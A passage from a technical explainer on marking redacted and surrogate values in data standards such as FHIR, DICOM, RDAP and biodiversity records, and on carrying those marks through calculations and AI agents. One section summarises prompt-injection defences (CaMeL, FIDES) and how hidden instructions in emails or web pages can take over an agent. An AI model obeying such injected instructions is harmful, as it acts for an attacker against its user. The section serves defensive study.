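where dom(a) is again the set of values that column a permits, and R is the set of values that real records could contain. A text column has plenty of room for such a mark. A column of birth dates from 1900 to today has none, because somebody could have been born on any of those days. An out-of-band mark avoids the problem because it doesn't use up one of the column's values.

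### Domain registrations

One of the most complete conventions covers replies from the servers that list who has registered an internet domain. Gould, Smith and colleagues, in *Redacted Fields in the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) Response*, require a server that hides part of a registration to add a list called "redacted". Each entry names a field, and can also give its exact position, the reason and one of four methods:

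| Method | What the server does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `removal` | Leaves the field out | No administrative contact |
| `emptyValue` | Keeps the field but empties it | A blank registrant name |
| `partialValue` | Cuts part of the value | An address with the city but not the street |
| `replacementValue` | Inserts a different value | An anonymised email address |

If an entry gives no method, the default is removal, so a server that inserts a fake email address needs to state the method.

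The standard forbids placeholder text such as "XXXX" because it doesn't fit the format of every field and so can't reliably signal a redaction. In a mailing-list poll at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, six participants ranked keeping the ban first and one preferred to make it non-binding. The standard's own sample of an unredacted record has "XXXX" as the registrant's identifier, so a program that searched for that string would report a redaction where there was none.

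Gould and colleagues also let a server omit an entry if revealing that the data exist would harm privacy, so a field without an entry may still have been hidden.

### Masked values in health records

FHIR is a widely used format for exchanging health records, maintained by the standards organisation HL7. HL7's *Data Absent Reason* (2026) defines an extension, or optional extra field, that records why a value is missing. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) lists the codes for this field, which include `masked` for information withheld for security or privacy, `asked-declined` for a patient who wouldn't answer, and `not-applicable`. With these codes, a reader can tell whether a filter removed Ellis's phone number or she refused to give it.

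A birth date in a FHIR file is a plain string with no room for an extension, so the code for why it is absent goes in a companion field called `_birthDate`. BC Government's *Data Absent Reason* does the same with `_gender` in British Columbia's patient registry. But FHIR guides don't always put `masked` in the same place. An example in HL7 Australia's *AU Core Implementation Guide* puts it in a coded field that would normally name a test. In a US public-health profile from HL7, senders mask a patient's race with the extension and also write "masked" in a required text field. A program that looks for masked values has to check all three places.

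HL7's older formats use a "null flavor", a code for the reason a valid value is missing. The code for masked data is MSK, which means that the information exists but the sender hasn't provided it, according to HL7's *NullFlavor* (2019). HL7 warns that both MSK and `masked` may themselves breach confidentiality. For example, if the result of Ellis's HIV test is masked, the reader learns that she was tested.

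US Core, the basic set of FHIR rules for American health systems, dealt with this by giving up some accuracy. In one change request, HL7 resolved that senders should use `unknown` for hidden values in mandatory fields, because `masked` might reveal more than recipients were entitled to know. This protects the secret, but a clinic that receives `unknown` may ask Ellis for a number the hospital already has. HL7 later received an objection that the wording seemed to discourage masking in general, and the committee accepted it by 21 votes to none. In version 9.0.0, HL7 asks senders to give the precise reason for missing data if they know it, but still makes an exception for suppressed data.

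### Labels for a whole record

The extension is for missing values, so it doesn't suit a surrogate. HL7 also has security labels, which describe what somebody has done to a record. HL7's *SecurityAlterationIntegrityObservationValue* defines these among others:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| REDACTED | Software removed parts that the recipient may not see |
| ABSTRED | Software made values less exact, for example by turning an age into a range |
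| PSEUDED | Software removed identifying parts, and the custodian may keep a key to reverse this |
| ANONYED | Software removed identifying parts, and nobody keeps a key |
| MASKED | Software encrypted some of the content for authorised readers |

"Masked" therefore means encrypted in this list and withheld in the other. None of the definitions describes a realistic substitute, although PSEUDED comes close.

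The definition of another label, SUBSETTED, includes a warning that the content may not be suitable as the basis for updating a record, which would have helped Cursor's users. But HL7 reserves SUBSETTED for removals unrelated to security. For security-related removals, it directs senders to REDACTED, whose definition has no such warning.

A label on the whole record doesn't show which values changed. The *De-Identification Handbook* from IHE, an organisation that promotes the use of health-data standards, follows an invented patient called John Smith through two stages. After the first, the whole record is labelled PSEUDED. His surname is now "StudySubject-a1b2c3d4" and his phone number is masked, but his birth date is still the original. After the second, the record is labelled ANONYED and the birth date is masked, with the age range 35–39 beside it. His postcode has been shortened from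 62701 to 627, but nothing marks that change, so a program might treat it as a typing error.

Some records don't even have a general label. HL7's draft guide *De-Identification, Anonymization, Redaction Toolkit Services* says it won't currently use the privacy labels from HL7's labelling guide, because its purpose is to remove identifying data. In *Bundle Example containing psuedonymized data*, part of the same draft, the names are marked as masked, but the birth dates and addresses look ordinary and are unmarked. One patient's address is in Austin, Texas, but has the six-digit postcode 560001. American postcodes have five or nine digits, and nothing in the record shows whether a filter or a typist made the mistake.

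HL7's *Security Labels* includes HTEST, for records created to test an application. This is the closest label to "fake", but it would apply to all of Ellis's record, including the values the filter left unchanged. Labeling single values would be better, and HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* provides an inline label for this, with an accompanying code, PROCESSINLINELABEL. The inline label extension was still a draft in HL7's *Inline Security Label* (2023).

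### Margaret Ellis's record in FHIR

FHIR keeps a patient's details and medicines in separate records. With every sensitive field masked, Ellis's would look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "resourceType": "Patient",
    "id": "p1",
    "meta": {"security": [{"code": "REDACTED"}]},
    "name": [{
      "extension": [{"url": "data-absent-reason", "valueCode": "masked"}]
    }],
    "_birthDate": {
      "extension": [{"url": "data-absent-reason", "valueCode": "masked"}]
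    },
    "telecom": [{
      "system": "phone",
      "extension": [{"url": "data-absent-reason", "valueCode": "masked"}]
    }],
    "address": [{
      "_postalCode": {
        "extension": [{"url": "data-absent-reason", "valueCode": "masked"}]
      }
    }]
  },
  {
    "resourceType": "MedicationStatement",
    "meta": {"security": [{"code": "REDACTED"}]},
    "status": "active",
    "medicationCodeableConcept": {"text": "Warfarin"},
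    "subject": {"reference": "Patient/p1"},
    "dosage": [{
      "timing": {"repeat": {"frequency": 1, "period": 1, "periodUnit": "d"}},
      "doseAndRate": [{
        "doseQuantity": {
          "extension": [{"url": "data-absent-reason", "valueCode": "masked"}]
        }
      }]
    }]
  }
]
```

(In a working file, each extension name is a full web identifier, and each label also names the code list it comes from.)

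A program that looks for the dose finds no number, so it can't calculate with a wrong one. The record still shows that Ellis takes warfarin, which reveals something about her health. To hide that too, the filter would have to mask the medicine's name or leave out the second record.

If the filter used surrogates, an inline label could mark the fake birth date:

```json
"birthDate": "1952-02-02",
"_birthDate": {
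  "extension": [{
    "url": "extension-inline-sec-label",
    "valueCoding": {"code": "PSEUDED"}
  }]
}
```

FHIR generally allows programs to ignore ordinary extensions such as these two marks. A program that ignores `masked` finds no birth date, while one that ignores the inline label finds 2 February 1952 and uses it. The fake dose of 5 mg, which should be 3 mg, also has no label on HL7's list that really fits, because PSEUDED concerns a patient's identity.

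### Medical images

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, stores details such as the patient's name and the scan date in the same file as the picture. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) requires de-identifying software to set the attribute Patient Identity Removed to YES and to record the method as a code, a text description or both. A long table then gives the action for each attribute:

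| Action | What the software does |
|---|---|
| X | Removes the attribute |
| Z | Empties it or inserts a dummy value |
| D | Inserts a dummy value |
| C | Replaces the content with something similar that doesn't identify anyone |
| K | Keeps it |
| U | Inserts a new identifier, used consistently across related files |

DICOM allows any dummy value that fits the attribute's type and doesn't identify the patient. In a teaching file, for example, the dummy name can describe the disease.

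The standard lists these action codes, but the image file doesn't include them. A program can still often work out which values are fake if it knows which profile the software followed. According to IHE, the action for a patient's sex is Z in the basic profile, but K under the option to retain patient characteristics. An "F" is therefore real if the software applied that option, and a dummy if it followed the basic profile alone. This works only if the software recorded its method as codes, since programs can't reliably interpret a free-text description. Action C also leaves some doubt about how much of the original text survives.

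DICOM has a separate attribute for dates, Longitudinal Temporal Information Modified. In the 2022 edition of the same document, its value is REMOVED if the software applied none of the options for keeping dates. DICOM's *Conformance* (2026) lists an option for keeping modified dates, and files that use it have the value MODIFIED. A reader who saw that value would know that Ellis's dates had been modified, but not that the shift was nine years.

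A DICOM file can also carry the original values in encrypted form, so an authorised hospital can restore them without a separate mapping table.

### Official statistics

Statistical agencies and central banks exchange figures in a format called SDMX, which can attach a one-letter observation status to each number. The number stays in a numeric field, and the letter goes beside it. A means a normal value, E an estimate, I an imputed value and Q a missing value that was suppressed. A separate confidentiality status can show that a figure is restricted.

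The closest status for a surrogate is I (imputed), but using it would be misleading. An agency imputes a value to get as close to the true value as it can, whereas a sanitizer picks a surrogate because it differs from the true value. An analyst might reasonably keep an imputed income when calculating an average, but has no reason to keep an invented dose.

Files of individual survey answers use similar flags. In the American Community Survey, the column AGEP holds a person's age and FAGEP shows whether the Census Bureau filled it in. Researchers used flags like these to find the match bias in union wages. But the flags record only how the Bureau dealt with missing answers, not what it changed for privacy, so users couldn't tell from them that ages had been altered. Biodiversity databases do have separate fields for locations that somebody has blurred or withheld.

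### Values reserved for examples and fiction

Some values have a valid format but belong to nobody, because an authority has set them aside:

| Type | Reserved values | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | example.com, example.org, example.net and any name ending in .example | No practical limit on addresses |
| IP addresses | 192.0.2.0–255, 198.51.100.0–255 and 203.0.113.0–255 | 768 |
| Newer IP addresses (IPv6) | Those beginning 2001:db8 | Far more than a filter could need |
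| North American phone numbers | 555-0100 to 555-0199 | 100 per area code |
| British phone numbers | Blocks such as 0113 496 0000–0999 in Leeds | 1,000 in that block |

Reserved values fall between redaction and ordinary surrogates. In the example record, Ellis's surrogate phone number is 0117 496 0385, from the Bristol block that the UK's communications regulator reserves for drama. A phone column accepts it, and a program with the list of reserved blocks can recognise it as fake. Ellis is invented too, so her "real" number comes from the reserved Leeds block. A message meant for her can't reach a stranger through a reserved number, but recognisable fakes don't help hide real values that the filter missed, as convincing ones can.

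Random picks from the small blocks often repeat. If a filter picks a random Leeds number for each of 1,000 patients, it will use only about 632 different numbers, by the same arithmetic as for fake names. Email addresses don't have this problem, because a filter can create as many as it needs, such as patient20417@example.com.

People also use unreserved phone numbers, believing they are safe. Gould and colleagues' sample registrar has the phone number 703-555-5555, which is outside the reserved range of 555-0100 to 555-0199. A program that recognised only the reserved range would treat this number as real.

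A reserved value shows that something is fake but not why. When Hugging Face replaced the email addresses in FineWeb with example addresses, the replacements were impossible to distinguish from example addresses that web authors had written themselves.

Many of the most important values, such as personal names, birth dates, ages and doses, have no range reserved for fakes, and reserving one would be difficult. If a standard reserved 5 mg to mean "fake", doctors could no longer record a real dose of 5 mg. No real dose is −1 mg, but a range check would reject that value, and without a range check it would distort the column's average. These fields need a separate mark beside the value to show that it is fake.

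### Tokens in AI tools

AI redaction tools mostly write their marks into the text, but they don't yet share a format. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, the manual for a service that monitors AI applications, describes two formats in one product. Filters in the application's own code write a mark that names the category of the removed value, such as `[REDACTED:email-address]`. A separate filter, which cleans requests before they reach the model, replaces every match with the word `redact`. A real message could easily contain that word, for example in a request to redact a contract. The replacement is also permanent, because Grafana keeps no table that maps it back to the original value.

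LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes a similar monitoring service that replaces passwords and keys with `[SECRET]`. The marker lets developers count leaked credentials after the service has removed them. LangWatch does not redact placeholders such as `YOUR_API_KEY`, because it considers unnecessary redaction as serious a fault as a leak.

| Tool or system | Token | Shows the kind of value | Distinguishes two values of one kind |
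|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | `[REDACTED]` | No | No |
| OpenClaw's settings page | `__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__` | No | No |
| Grafana, application code | `[REDACTED:email-address]` | Yes | No |
| Grafana, request filter | `redact` | No | No |
| LangWatch | `[SECRET]` | Only that it is a credential | No |
| Presidio | `<PHONE_NUMBER>` | Yes | No |
| MemPrivacy | `<EMAIL_1>` | Yes | Yes |
| PromptGraph | `[P1]` | No | Yes |

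A program that searches for "[REDACTED" finds the tokens from Cursor and Grafana's application code but misses the other six. Searching for anything in square brackets would find more of them, but also footnote numbers and code. The categories help a model, as the memory tests showed, but anyone who reads `[REDACTED:github-pat]` also learns that the user has an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub.

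The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool mark its whole result as an error and attach custom metadata, but it defines no code for a value that a filter has withheld or replaced. Two tools could therefore mark the same fake dose in incompatible ways.

The domain-registration format would suit this purpose, since it was designed for JSON, the format that MCP uses. A hospital's tool could return Ellis's surrogate dose like this:

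```json
{
  "daily_warfarin_mg": 5,
  "redacted": [
    {
      "name": {"description": "Daily warfarin dose"},
      "postPath": "$.daily_warfarin_mg",
      "method": "replacementValue"
    }
  ]
}
```

The dose is still a number, and the list identifies which value is fake. But an agent could overlook the list and use the 5, so the hospital should leave the number out unless a program requires one.

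### How the conventions compare

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because almost any mark reveals that there was something to hide.

| Convention | Software can read it | Never equals a real value | Fits the field's type | Shows what the filter did | Reveals nothing about the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in AI tools | Only if it knows the tool's format | Usually, but not `redact` | In text fields only | No | Some show the kind of value |
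| Reserved example values | Yes, with a list of the ranges | Yes | Yes, where a range exists | No | Yes, if chosen at random |
| FHIR `masked` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withholding only | Suggests that a value exists |
| HL7 null flavor MSK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withholding only | Confirms that a value exists |
| HL7 security labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, and usually for the whole record | Mostly |
| DICOM attributes | Yes, if the method is coded | Yes | Yes | Often, after looking up the profile | Mostly |
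| SDMX observation status | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suppression or imputation | Q suggests that a figure exists |
| Survey imputation flags | Yes | Yes | Yes | Imputation only | Yes |
| Domain-registration list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the server states the method | Confirms that a value exists, unless the server omits the entry |

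## Keeping the mark attached as data moves

A mark helps only if it reaches the person or program that uses the value. The nature website iNaturalist replaces the locations of many threatened species with fake ones and marks each replacement. Once other databases copy the records, the marks are easy to miss, and at least one copy has lost part of them.

### Random locations for rare species

Volunteers post photographs of wild plants and animals on iNaturalist, with the place and date. Exact locations could help poachers, so the site hides them for many threatened species. According to *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, by Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, iNaturalist divides the map into cells of 0.2° of latitude by 0.2° of longitude and shows a random point from the same cell instead of the true location. Observers can also choose to hide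 the location of any of their own records this way.

At the equator a cell is about 22 km on each side, so the fake point is about 12 km from the true one on average and at most 31 km. (Callaghan and colleagues write that the cells grow towards the poles, but lines of longitude converge there, so the cells shrink.)

Every week iNaturalist sends its openly licensed "research grade" records to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database that many ecologists use. Research grade means that a record has the necessary details and that enough users agree on the species. It doesn't mean that the location is real. The fake points travel to GBIF with the warnings in two other fields:

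| Field | Example | Why a reader may miss the point |
|---|---|---|
| `coordinateUncertaintyInMeters` | 28329 | Old museum specimens can have equally large values |
| `informationWithheld` | "Coordinate uncertainty increased to 28329m at the request of the observer" | The wording gives no hint that the point is random |

The uncertainty is the cell's diagonal, the longest distance between any two points in it, so a circle of that radius around the fake point always contains the true one. A diagonal of 28,329 m means the cell is about 38° from the equator.

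In the iNaturalist forum thread *Do Private observations impact observation's utility for research?*, a researcher who had used the data extensively was surprised to learn that some coordinates were fake. The researcher had assumed that "research grade" excluded such records, and didn't filter by uncertainty because that field is filled in inconsistently across the many datasets on GBIF. The researcher found the `informationWithheld` field only when downloading a sample to check.

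Even people who knew about the warnings could misread them. One user told the researcher that every obscured record on GBIF carries a notice, but the record they linked to as an example wasn't obscured. Its notice referred to rounding the coordinates from ten decimal places to six, which moves a point by a few centimetres at most. Another user pointed out that the phrase "at the request of the observer" also appears when iNaturalist has hidden a location automatically.

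Several users argued that the data weren't wrong, because the true location lies within the stated uncertainty. They compared an obscured record to an old specimen labelled "Chicago, IL", which nobody should place at the exact centre of the city. This is a fair defence of the full record, but a program that reads only the latitude and longitude still gets a false location.

Filtering by uncertainty works if the limit is low enough. NatureServe, a conservation organisation, tells users of its mapping tool that a limit of 20,000 m excludes obscured points. That limit works at every latitude because every cell is about 22 km from north to south, so its diagonal is at least that long. A limit of 30,000 m would let through obscured records from anywhere more than about 25° from the equator.

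Readers can't filter by a field that wasn't copied with the data. *Biodiversity data portals as methodological filters for iNaturalist*, a 2026 preprint, compares the records on iNaturalist, GBIF and the mapping service ArcGIS Online. The ArcGIS version has less information about locations and obscuration, which can mislead users about where sensitive species live. Esri, the company behind ArcGIS, explains in a blog post that the dataset hides the exact locations of threatened species, but someone who adds the data to a map may never see that post.

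The preprint also reports that restrictive licences keep an average of 26.1% of research-grade records out of GBIF. Those records have no rows in GBIF, so there is no field to hold a mark.

Records can also lose protection when they are copied to another site. iNaturalist shows only the month and year of an obscured record, but the copy on GBIF has the exact date. If the observer posted other photographs that day with their true locations, a poacher could use the date to narrow down where the obscured record was made.

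### Effects on range maps

Ecologists enter these records into species distribution models, which use the places where people have found a species to estimate what climate and terrain it needs, then predict where else it could live. When a location is fake, the model bases its estimate on the temperature and altitude of the wrong place.

Contreras Díaz, Nori and colleagues (2023), in *Well-intentioned initiatives hinder understanding biodiversity conservation*, measured the effect on models of three amphibians from the mountains of central Argentina, including one that lives in a tiny area and one that is widespread. They modelled each species with accurate locations, then altered the locations in 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the records using iNaturalist's method. The models gave misleading ranges and climate requirements even when only a small share of records was altered. They also found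 that iNaturalist had supplied most of GBIF's records of threatened vertebrates since 2011, so ecologists who study these animals can hardly avoid the problem.

*Impact of obscured data on species distribution models* (2025) describes a similar test in South Korea with an endangered frog, turtle and lizard. The researchers uploaded their own field records to iNaturalist and compared the obscured versions with the originals. The fake points had different altitudes and habitats, and models based on them predicted different ranges. The team then checked 170 published articles that had used iNaturalist records, and only four acknowledged the obscured data. They concluded that most researchers don't know that the site obscures data. Some researchers may have removed the obscured records without mentioning it, or studied species that the site doesn't obscure, so awareness is probably higher than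 4 in 170.

In a larger study, *Species distribution models affected by positional uncertainty*, Gábor, Jetz and colleagues (2023) fitted more than 628,000 models, nearly all for invented species whose true needs they knew. Location errors made the predictions worse in every scenario, but did less damage to conclusions about which conditions a species needs, especially where conditions change gradually across the landscape. The Argentine team found those conclusions misleading too, perhaps because moving a location 12 km in the mountains can change its altitude by hundreds of metres.

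Random errors in location can also bias the results in one direction, unlike the noise in the hospital example, which only flattened the slope. Gábor and colleagues describe a species that lives on mountaintops. Any move from the summit leads downhill, so the fake locations always make the species seem to live lower than it does.

Deleting every obscured record also causes problems. Smith, Henderson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Including imprecisely georeferenced specimens improves accuracy* that using only precise records can leave out part of a species' range. According to Gábor and colleagues, later work by Smith's team found that doing so makes ranges look much smaller and exaggerates the threat from climate change.

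If the marks are intact, an analyst can decide case by case how to handle obscured records. A conservation researcher in the forum thread counts populations as separate when they are more than 1 km apart, so several random points from one population could look like several populations. The researcher normally drops obscured records, but occasionally keeps one if it is the only record of the species within 30 km. *Using unstructured crowd-sourced data to evaluate urban tolerance of terrestrial native animal species*, a study of wildlife around Los Angeles, dropped any species with more than 60% of its records obscured. Callaghan and colleagues suggest treating each record as a circle and checking whether it overlaps the area of interest.

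### GBIF's advice: round, and keep the reason with the record

GBIF's guide *Current Best Practices for Generalizing Sensitive Species Occurrence Data* (Chapman, 2020) advises against using random points. It recommends rounding coordinates instead, to between 0.1° and 0.001° depending on the species' sensitivity. For the most sensitive species, it recommends releasing only a large region or nothing.

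If a frog were recorded at latitude −31.4273 and longitude −64.7916, rounding to 0.1° would give −31.4 and −64.8, which is imprecise but true. iNaturalist's method might instead give −31.5148 and −64.6621, a false location that looks exact. In Chapman's survey for GBIF, some data holders were comfortable with showing a species somewhere in a large square but "aghast" at faking a precise point.

Rounded coordinates still need a mark. Software may store −31.4 as −31.400000, and an analyst who mistakes this for an exact location may run a climate model for the wrong place. According to *Quality-checked species records from the German citizen science platform ArtenFinder*, ArtenFinder gives the centre of a 5 km square for sensitive species, which also looks like a precise point. But all the sensitive records in one square share the same coordinates, so the repetition may show that they are approximate.

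Chapman wants the reason for any restriction to stay with the record as metadata. In 2020 Darwin Core, the standard format for such records, had only general fields for this, including `informationWithheld` and `dataGeneralizations`. Chapman listed more specific ones that the standard's maintainers had been asked to add:

| Proposed field | Content |
|---|---|
| `dataSensitiveIndicator` | Yes or no |
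| `dataSensitiveReason` | The main reason for the restriction |
| `dataSensitiveComments` | Further explanation |
| `sensitiveDateForReview` | When somebody should reconsider it |
| `precisionDataProvided` | For example, 0.1° |
| `precisionDataStored` | For example, 0.0001° |

A researcher can use the last two fields to judge whether it is worth asking for better data. The review date matters because copies become outdated. If iNaturalist stops hiding a species' locations, its next export can update GBIF, but a file downloaded last year will still contain the random points.

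In a text field, the warning can go in the value itself. Chapman advises against leaving a hidden locality blank and suggests replacing it with a sentence explaining that it was removed to protect the species. Any program that copies the locality then copies the warning too. A latitude field can't hold a sentence, so its warning has to go in a second field and is lost if a later program doesn't copy that field.

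Warnings also have to reach copies that already exist. Plant collectors often take four to six specimens from one place and send them to different institutions. If one institution later decides the species is sensitive and hides the location, another may keep publishing it.

### Recording where a value came from

`informationWithheld` describes a single record. When a program combines that record with others, the result needs metadata describing its own history, called a provenance label. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published a general model for this metadata in *PROV-DM* (2013).

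PROV has three basic building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a number or a file. An activity is something that happened to it, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. Suppose a filter replaces Margaret Ellis's warfarin dose of 3 mg with 5 mg, and a pharmacy's program then works out how many 1 mg tablets she needs for 28 days. In PROV's notation, the history could look like this:

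```
entity(ex:dose, [ex:value="5 mg", ex:status="surrogate"])
activity(ex:sanitize)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:dose, ex:sanitize, -)
agent(ex:privacy_filter)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:sanitize, ex:privacy_filter, -)

entity(ex:tablets, [ex:value="140"])
activity(ex:count_tablets)
used(ex:count_tablets, ex:dose, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:tablets, ex:count_tablets, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:tablets, ex:dose)
```

A program can follow the links back from the 140 tablets and find that the dose was fake. PROV has no standard term for a surrogate, so `ex:status` is an invented attribute that both sides would have to agree on. The history also shows which values the filter replaced. If a hospital leaves fake names unmarked so that readers can't pick out the real names its filter missed, it should send the history only to trusted recipients.

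Databases can record such links automatically, but they have to record the right ones. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a value in a query result. Where-provenance is the place the database copied the value from, and why-provenance is the set of input records that caused it to appear.

Suppose the filter changes doses but not names, and a doctor asks for the names of all patients who take more than 4 mg of warfarin a day. Ellis is wrongly listed because of her fake 5 mg dose. The where-provenance of her name doesn't reveal the fake dose, because the database copied the name from a field that the filter never changed. The why-provenance leads to the record that contains the fake dose.

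The same query can leave out a patient who really takes 6 mg but whose record now shows 2 mg. The results have no row for that patient where a warning could go, so the database has to label the whole list as well as the names on it.

### The label of a result

PROV records the links but doesn't decide how far to trust a result. A simple rule is to give each result the least trustworthy label among its inputs:

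label(result) = min(label(input 1), …, label(input n))

For this the labels need an order. One possibility, from most to least trustworthy, is:

original > generalised > unlabelled > surrogate

A generalised value, such as a rounded location, is true but vague. An unlabelled value ranks lower because it may be real or fake. If software treated every unlabelled value as "original", it would present fake values that had lost their warning labels as real, as could happen to iNaturalist's records on ArcGIS.

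In Ellis's record, with the surrogates from the earlier examples and today's real date in August 2026, the rule works like this:

| Result | Inputs | Label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 tablets for 28 days | Dose (surrogate), number of days (original) | Surrogate | No, she needs 84 |
| Age 74 | Birth date (surrogate), today's date (original) | Surrogate | No, she is 65 |
| Nearest pharmacy is in Bristol | Postcode (surrogate), pharmacy list (original) | Surrogate | No, she lives in Leeds |
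| 47 days between her two visits | Two shifted dates (surrogates) | Surrogate | Yes |
| She takes warfarin | Name of the drug (original) | Original | Yes |

The rule catches all three wrong results but also rejects the 47 days, which are correct.

### Results that the replacement leaves unchanged

Software can restore the better label when the replacement couldn't have affected the result. If x is the original, s is any surrogate the filter could have chosen and f is the calculation, the condition is

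f(s) = f(x) for every possible s

The interval between two visits meets this condition because shifting both dates by the same amount, whatever that amount is, leaves the interval unchanged. A count of different patients meets it if the filter always uses the same fake name for a given person and never uses one fake name for two people.

A result that happens to be right doesn't qualify. Ellis is over 18 by both her real birth date and her fake one. But if the filter could also have picked a birth date in 2012, a program with only the fake date has no good evidence that she is an adult.

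To apply the exception, software needs to know how the filter works, so "surrogate" alone is too little information. For dates, the label should give the method and a group, for example "shifted, patient p1". A program can then trust the interval between two dates in the same group. If it subtracts Ellis's visit from another patient's, the result is

t′₂ − t′₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + (δ₂ − δ₁)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two patients' offsets. These don't cancel, so the result keeps the surrogate label.

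The exception also applies to iNaturalist's random points, which never leave their 0.2° cell. A map that counts records by 0.2° or 1° cell is exactly right, since each 1° cell contains 25 whole 0.2° cells. A map with 1 km squares is wrong almost everywhere. A count by county may be wrong near the borders, where a random point can land on the other side.

If trusted software restores the real dose before calculating, as in the earlier tablet example, the result gets the original label. Restoring the dose only in the final answer doesn't improve the label of the 140.

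### Labels that AI agents already carry

Some AI agents already use labels like these to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email the agent will read. The labels record whether an attacker could have influenced a value and who is allowed to see it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. Suppose Ellis asks an assistant to email her test results to the doctor named in her latest letter. One language model, which sees only her request, writes a short program to find the letter, extract the address and send the results. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the letter and extracts the address. The software that runs the program labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before sending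 the email. If a stranger could have written the letter, the software can stop or ask Ellis to confirm.

CaMeL also has a strict mode for programs that make decisions. If a program orders a blood test only when the dose exceeds 4 mg, the order depends on the dose even though it doesn't contain the number. Strict mode attaches the dose's label to the order, much as why-provenance links Ellis's place on the doctor's list to her dose.

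On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also cost more to run because it used nearly three times as many tokens. These results are from 2025, and the gap in completed tasks may be smaller with current models.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses a single planning model that chooses each step as it goes. If that model read an untrusted email, everything it did afterwards would have to carry the untrusted label. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the email, for example with yes or no. This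 design works least well when the email has to determine what the agent does next, because a policy that blocks an attacker's instructions also blocks legitimate ones.

Neither system would catch Ellis's fake dose, because its source is trustworthy. A hospital's database returned it, and no attacker touched it. Replaced values need a separate label for whether the value is real:

| Value | Could an attacker have written it? | Who may see it? | Is it real? |
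|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg in the hospital's record | No | Ellis and her clinic | Yes |
| 5 mg from the privacy filter | No | Anyone the filter's output may reach | No |
| "Most patients take 5 mg", on a web page | Yes | Anyone | Unknown |

Restoring a value changes two of these labels at once. When software replaces the fake 5 mg with the original 3 mg, the value becomes real but also private, so the system has to check again where it may send it.

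Labels for replaced values might reduce task success less than CaMeL's do. An email can contain instructions that take over an agent, so FIDES has to keep it away from the planning model. A replaced value such as the number 5 contains no instructions, so the model can read it safely, and software needs to check the label only when the agent acts on the number or reports it. But nobody seems to have measured this, and the result would depend on how many tasks use replaced values. The sanitizer would also have to supply the label in a format the agent's software can read, and MCP doesn't yet define one.

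### When everything ends up with a warning

The strict rule works badly for large calculations. If a filter has replaced a share p of the values at random, the chance that a result based on n values includes at least one surrogate is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of values are replaced, the chance that a total includes at least one replaced value is about 10% for ten values, 63% for a hundred and over 99.99% for a thousand. Almost every total in a hospital's annual report would carry the surrogate label, and readers would soon learn to ignore it.

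For totals and averages, the amount of replacement is more useful than a simple yes or no. Suppose 10 of 1,000 warfarin doses are fake, and every dose, real or fake, is between 0.5 and 20 mg. Each replacement can change a dose by at most 19.5 mg, so the average can be wrong by at most

10 × 19.5 / 1,000 ≈ 0.2 mg

A label reading "10 of 1,000 replaced, error at most 0.2 mg" lets the reader decide whether the average is good enough. The share of values replaced can also help an analyst correct a slope, under the conditions described earlier.

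The bound does not help with an individual patient, or with the highest dose in the hospital, which a single fake value can determine. Software would therefore need different rules for different calculations, and could keep the strict rule wherever nobody has worked out a better one.

Language models make the problem worse because software can't trace which parts of a prompt influenced which parts of the answer. The cautious approach is to give the whole answer the worst label of anything the model has read. One fake phone number early in a long conversation would then put a warning on everything that follows, including answers unrelated to the number. FIDES limits this by hiding values in variables, because a value the model hasn't seen can't affect what it writes.

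### Summaries that drop the label

The opposite error is more likely in practice, because most software passes text from one model to another with no labels at all. Suppose an assistant receives Ellis's surrogate record with a correct label on every field and writes this summary for a nurse:

> Ms Whitaker, 74, lives in Bristol and takes a fairly high dose of warfarin. She needs 140 tablets for the next four weeks.

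Every detail about her except the drug is false or based on a false value, and all the labels are gone. If the assistant saves the summary to its memory, a later conversation will start from these sentences instead of the labelled record.

Searching the summary for known surrogates would find only "Whitaker", because the summary replaces the birth date with an age, the postcode with a city, and the dose with a description and a number of tablets. A general notice at the top, like the header that Osborne and colleagues' software adds to its files, would warn the nurse that some details are fake, but she still wouldn't know that the drug is real.

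Software can keep more precise labels if the model leaves gaps for the values. The model would write "takes {dose} mg of warfarin and needs {tablets} tablets", and the software would either fill in both numbers and mark them as fake, or restore the real dose and calculate that 84 tablets are needed. This works for figures and names but not for descriptions such as "a fairly high dose", which the model bases on a number it has read.

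For such judgements, the model could tag each sentence with the identifier of the field it relied on. Software would look up those fields' labels and apply the rule to each sentence, so "takes warfarin" would stay original while "a fairly high dose" would count as a surrogate. The model may cite the wrong field or leave one out, so any sentence without a valid reference should get the worst label in the record.

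Even then, the nurse may copy the sentence into an email without the label. A warning inside the sentence, such as "5 mg (not the real dose)", is more likely to be copied along with the dose. Chapman wants museums to write the explanation into the locality field for the same reason.

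## How an agent should handle a value that may have been replaced

Most values reach an agent without a label marking them as real or fake, so the agent needs a way to handle values that could be either. Nobody has tested the four steps below together, and few of the experiments they are based on used surrogates.

| Step | What to do | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out whether a sanitizer sits upstream, and treat its unlabelled values as unknown | Advice, plus a proof that no agent can detect a perfect fake |
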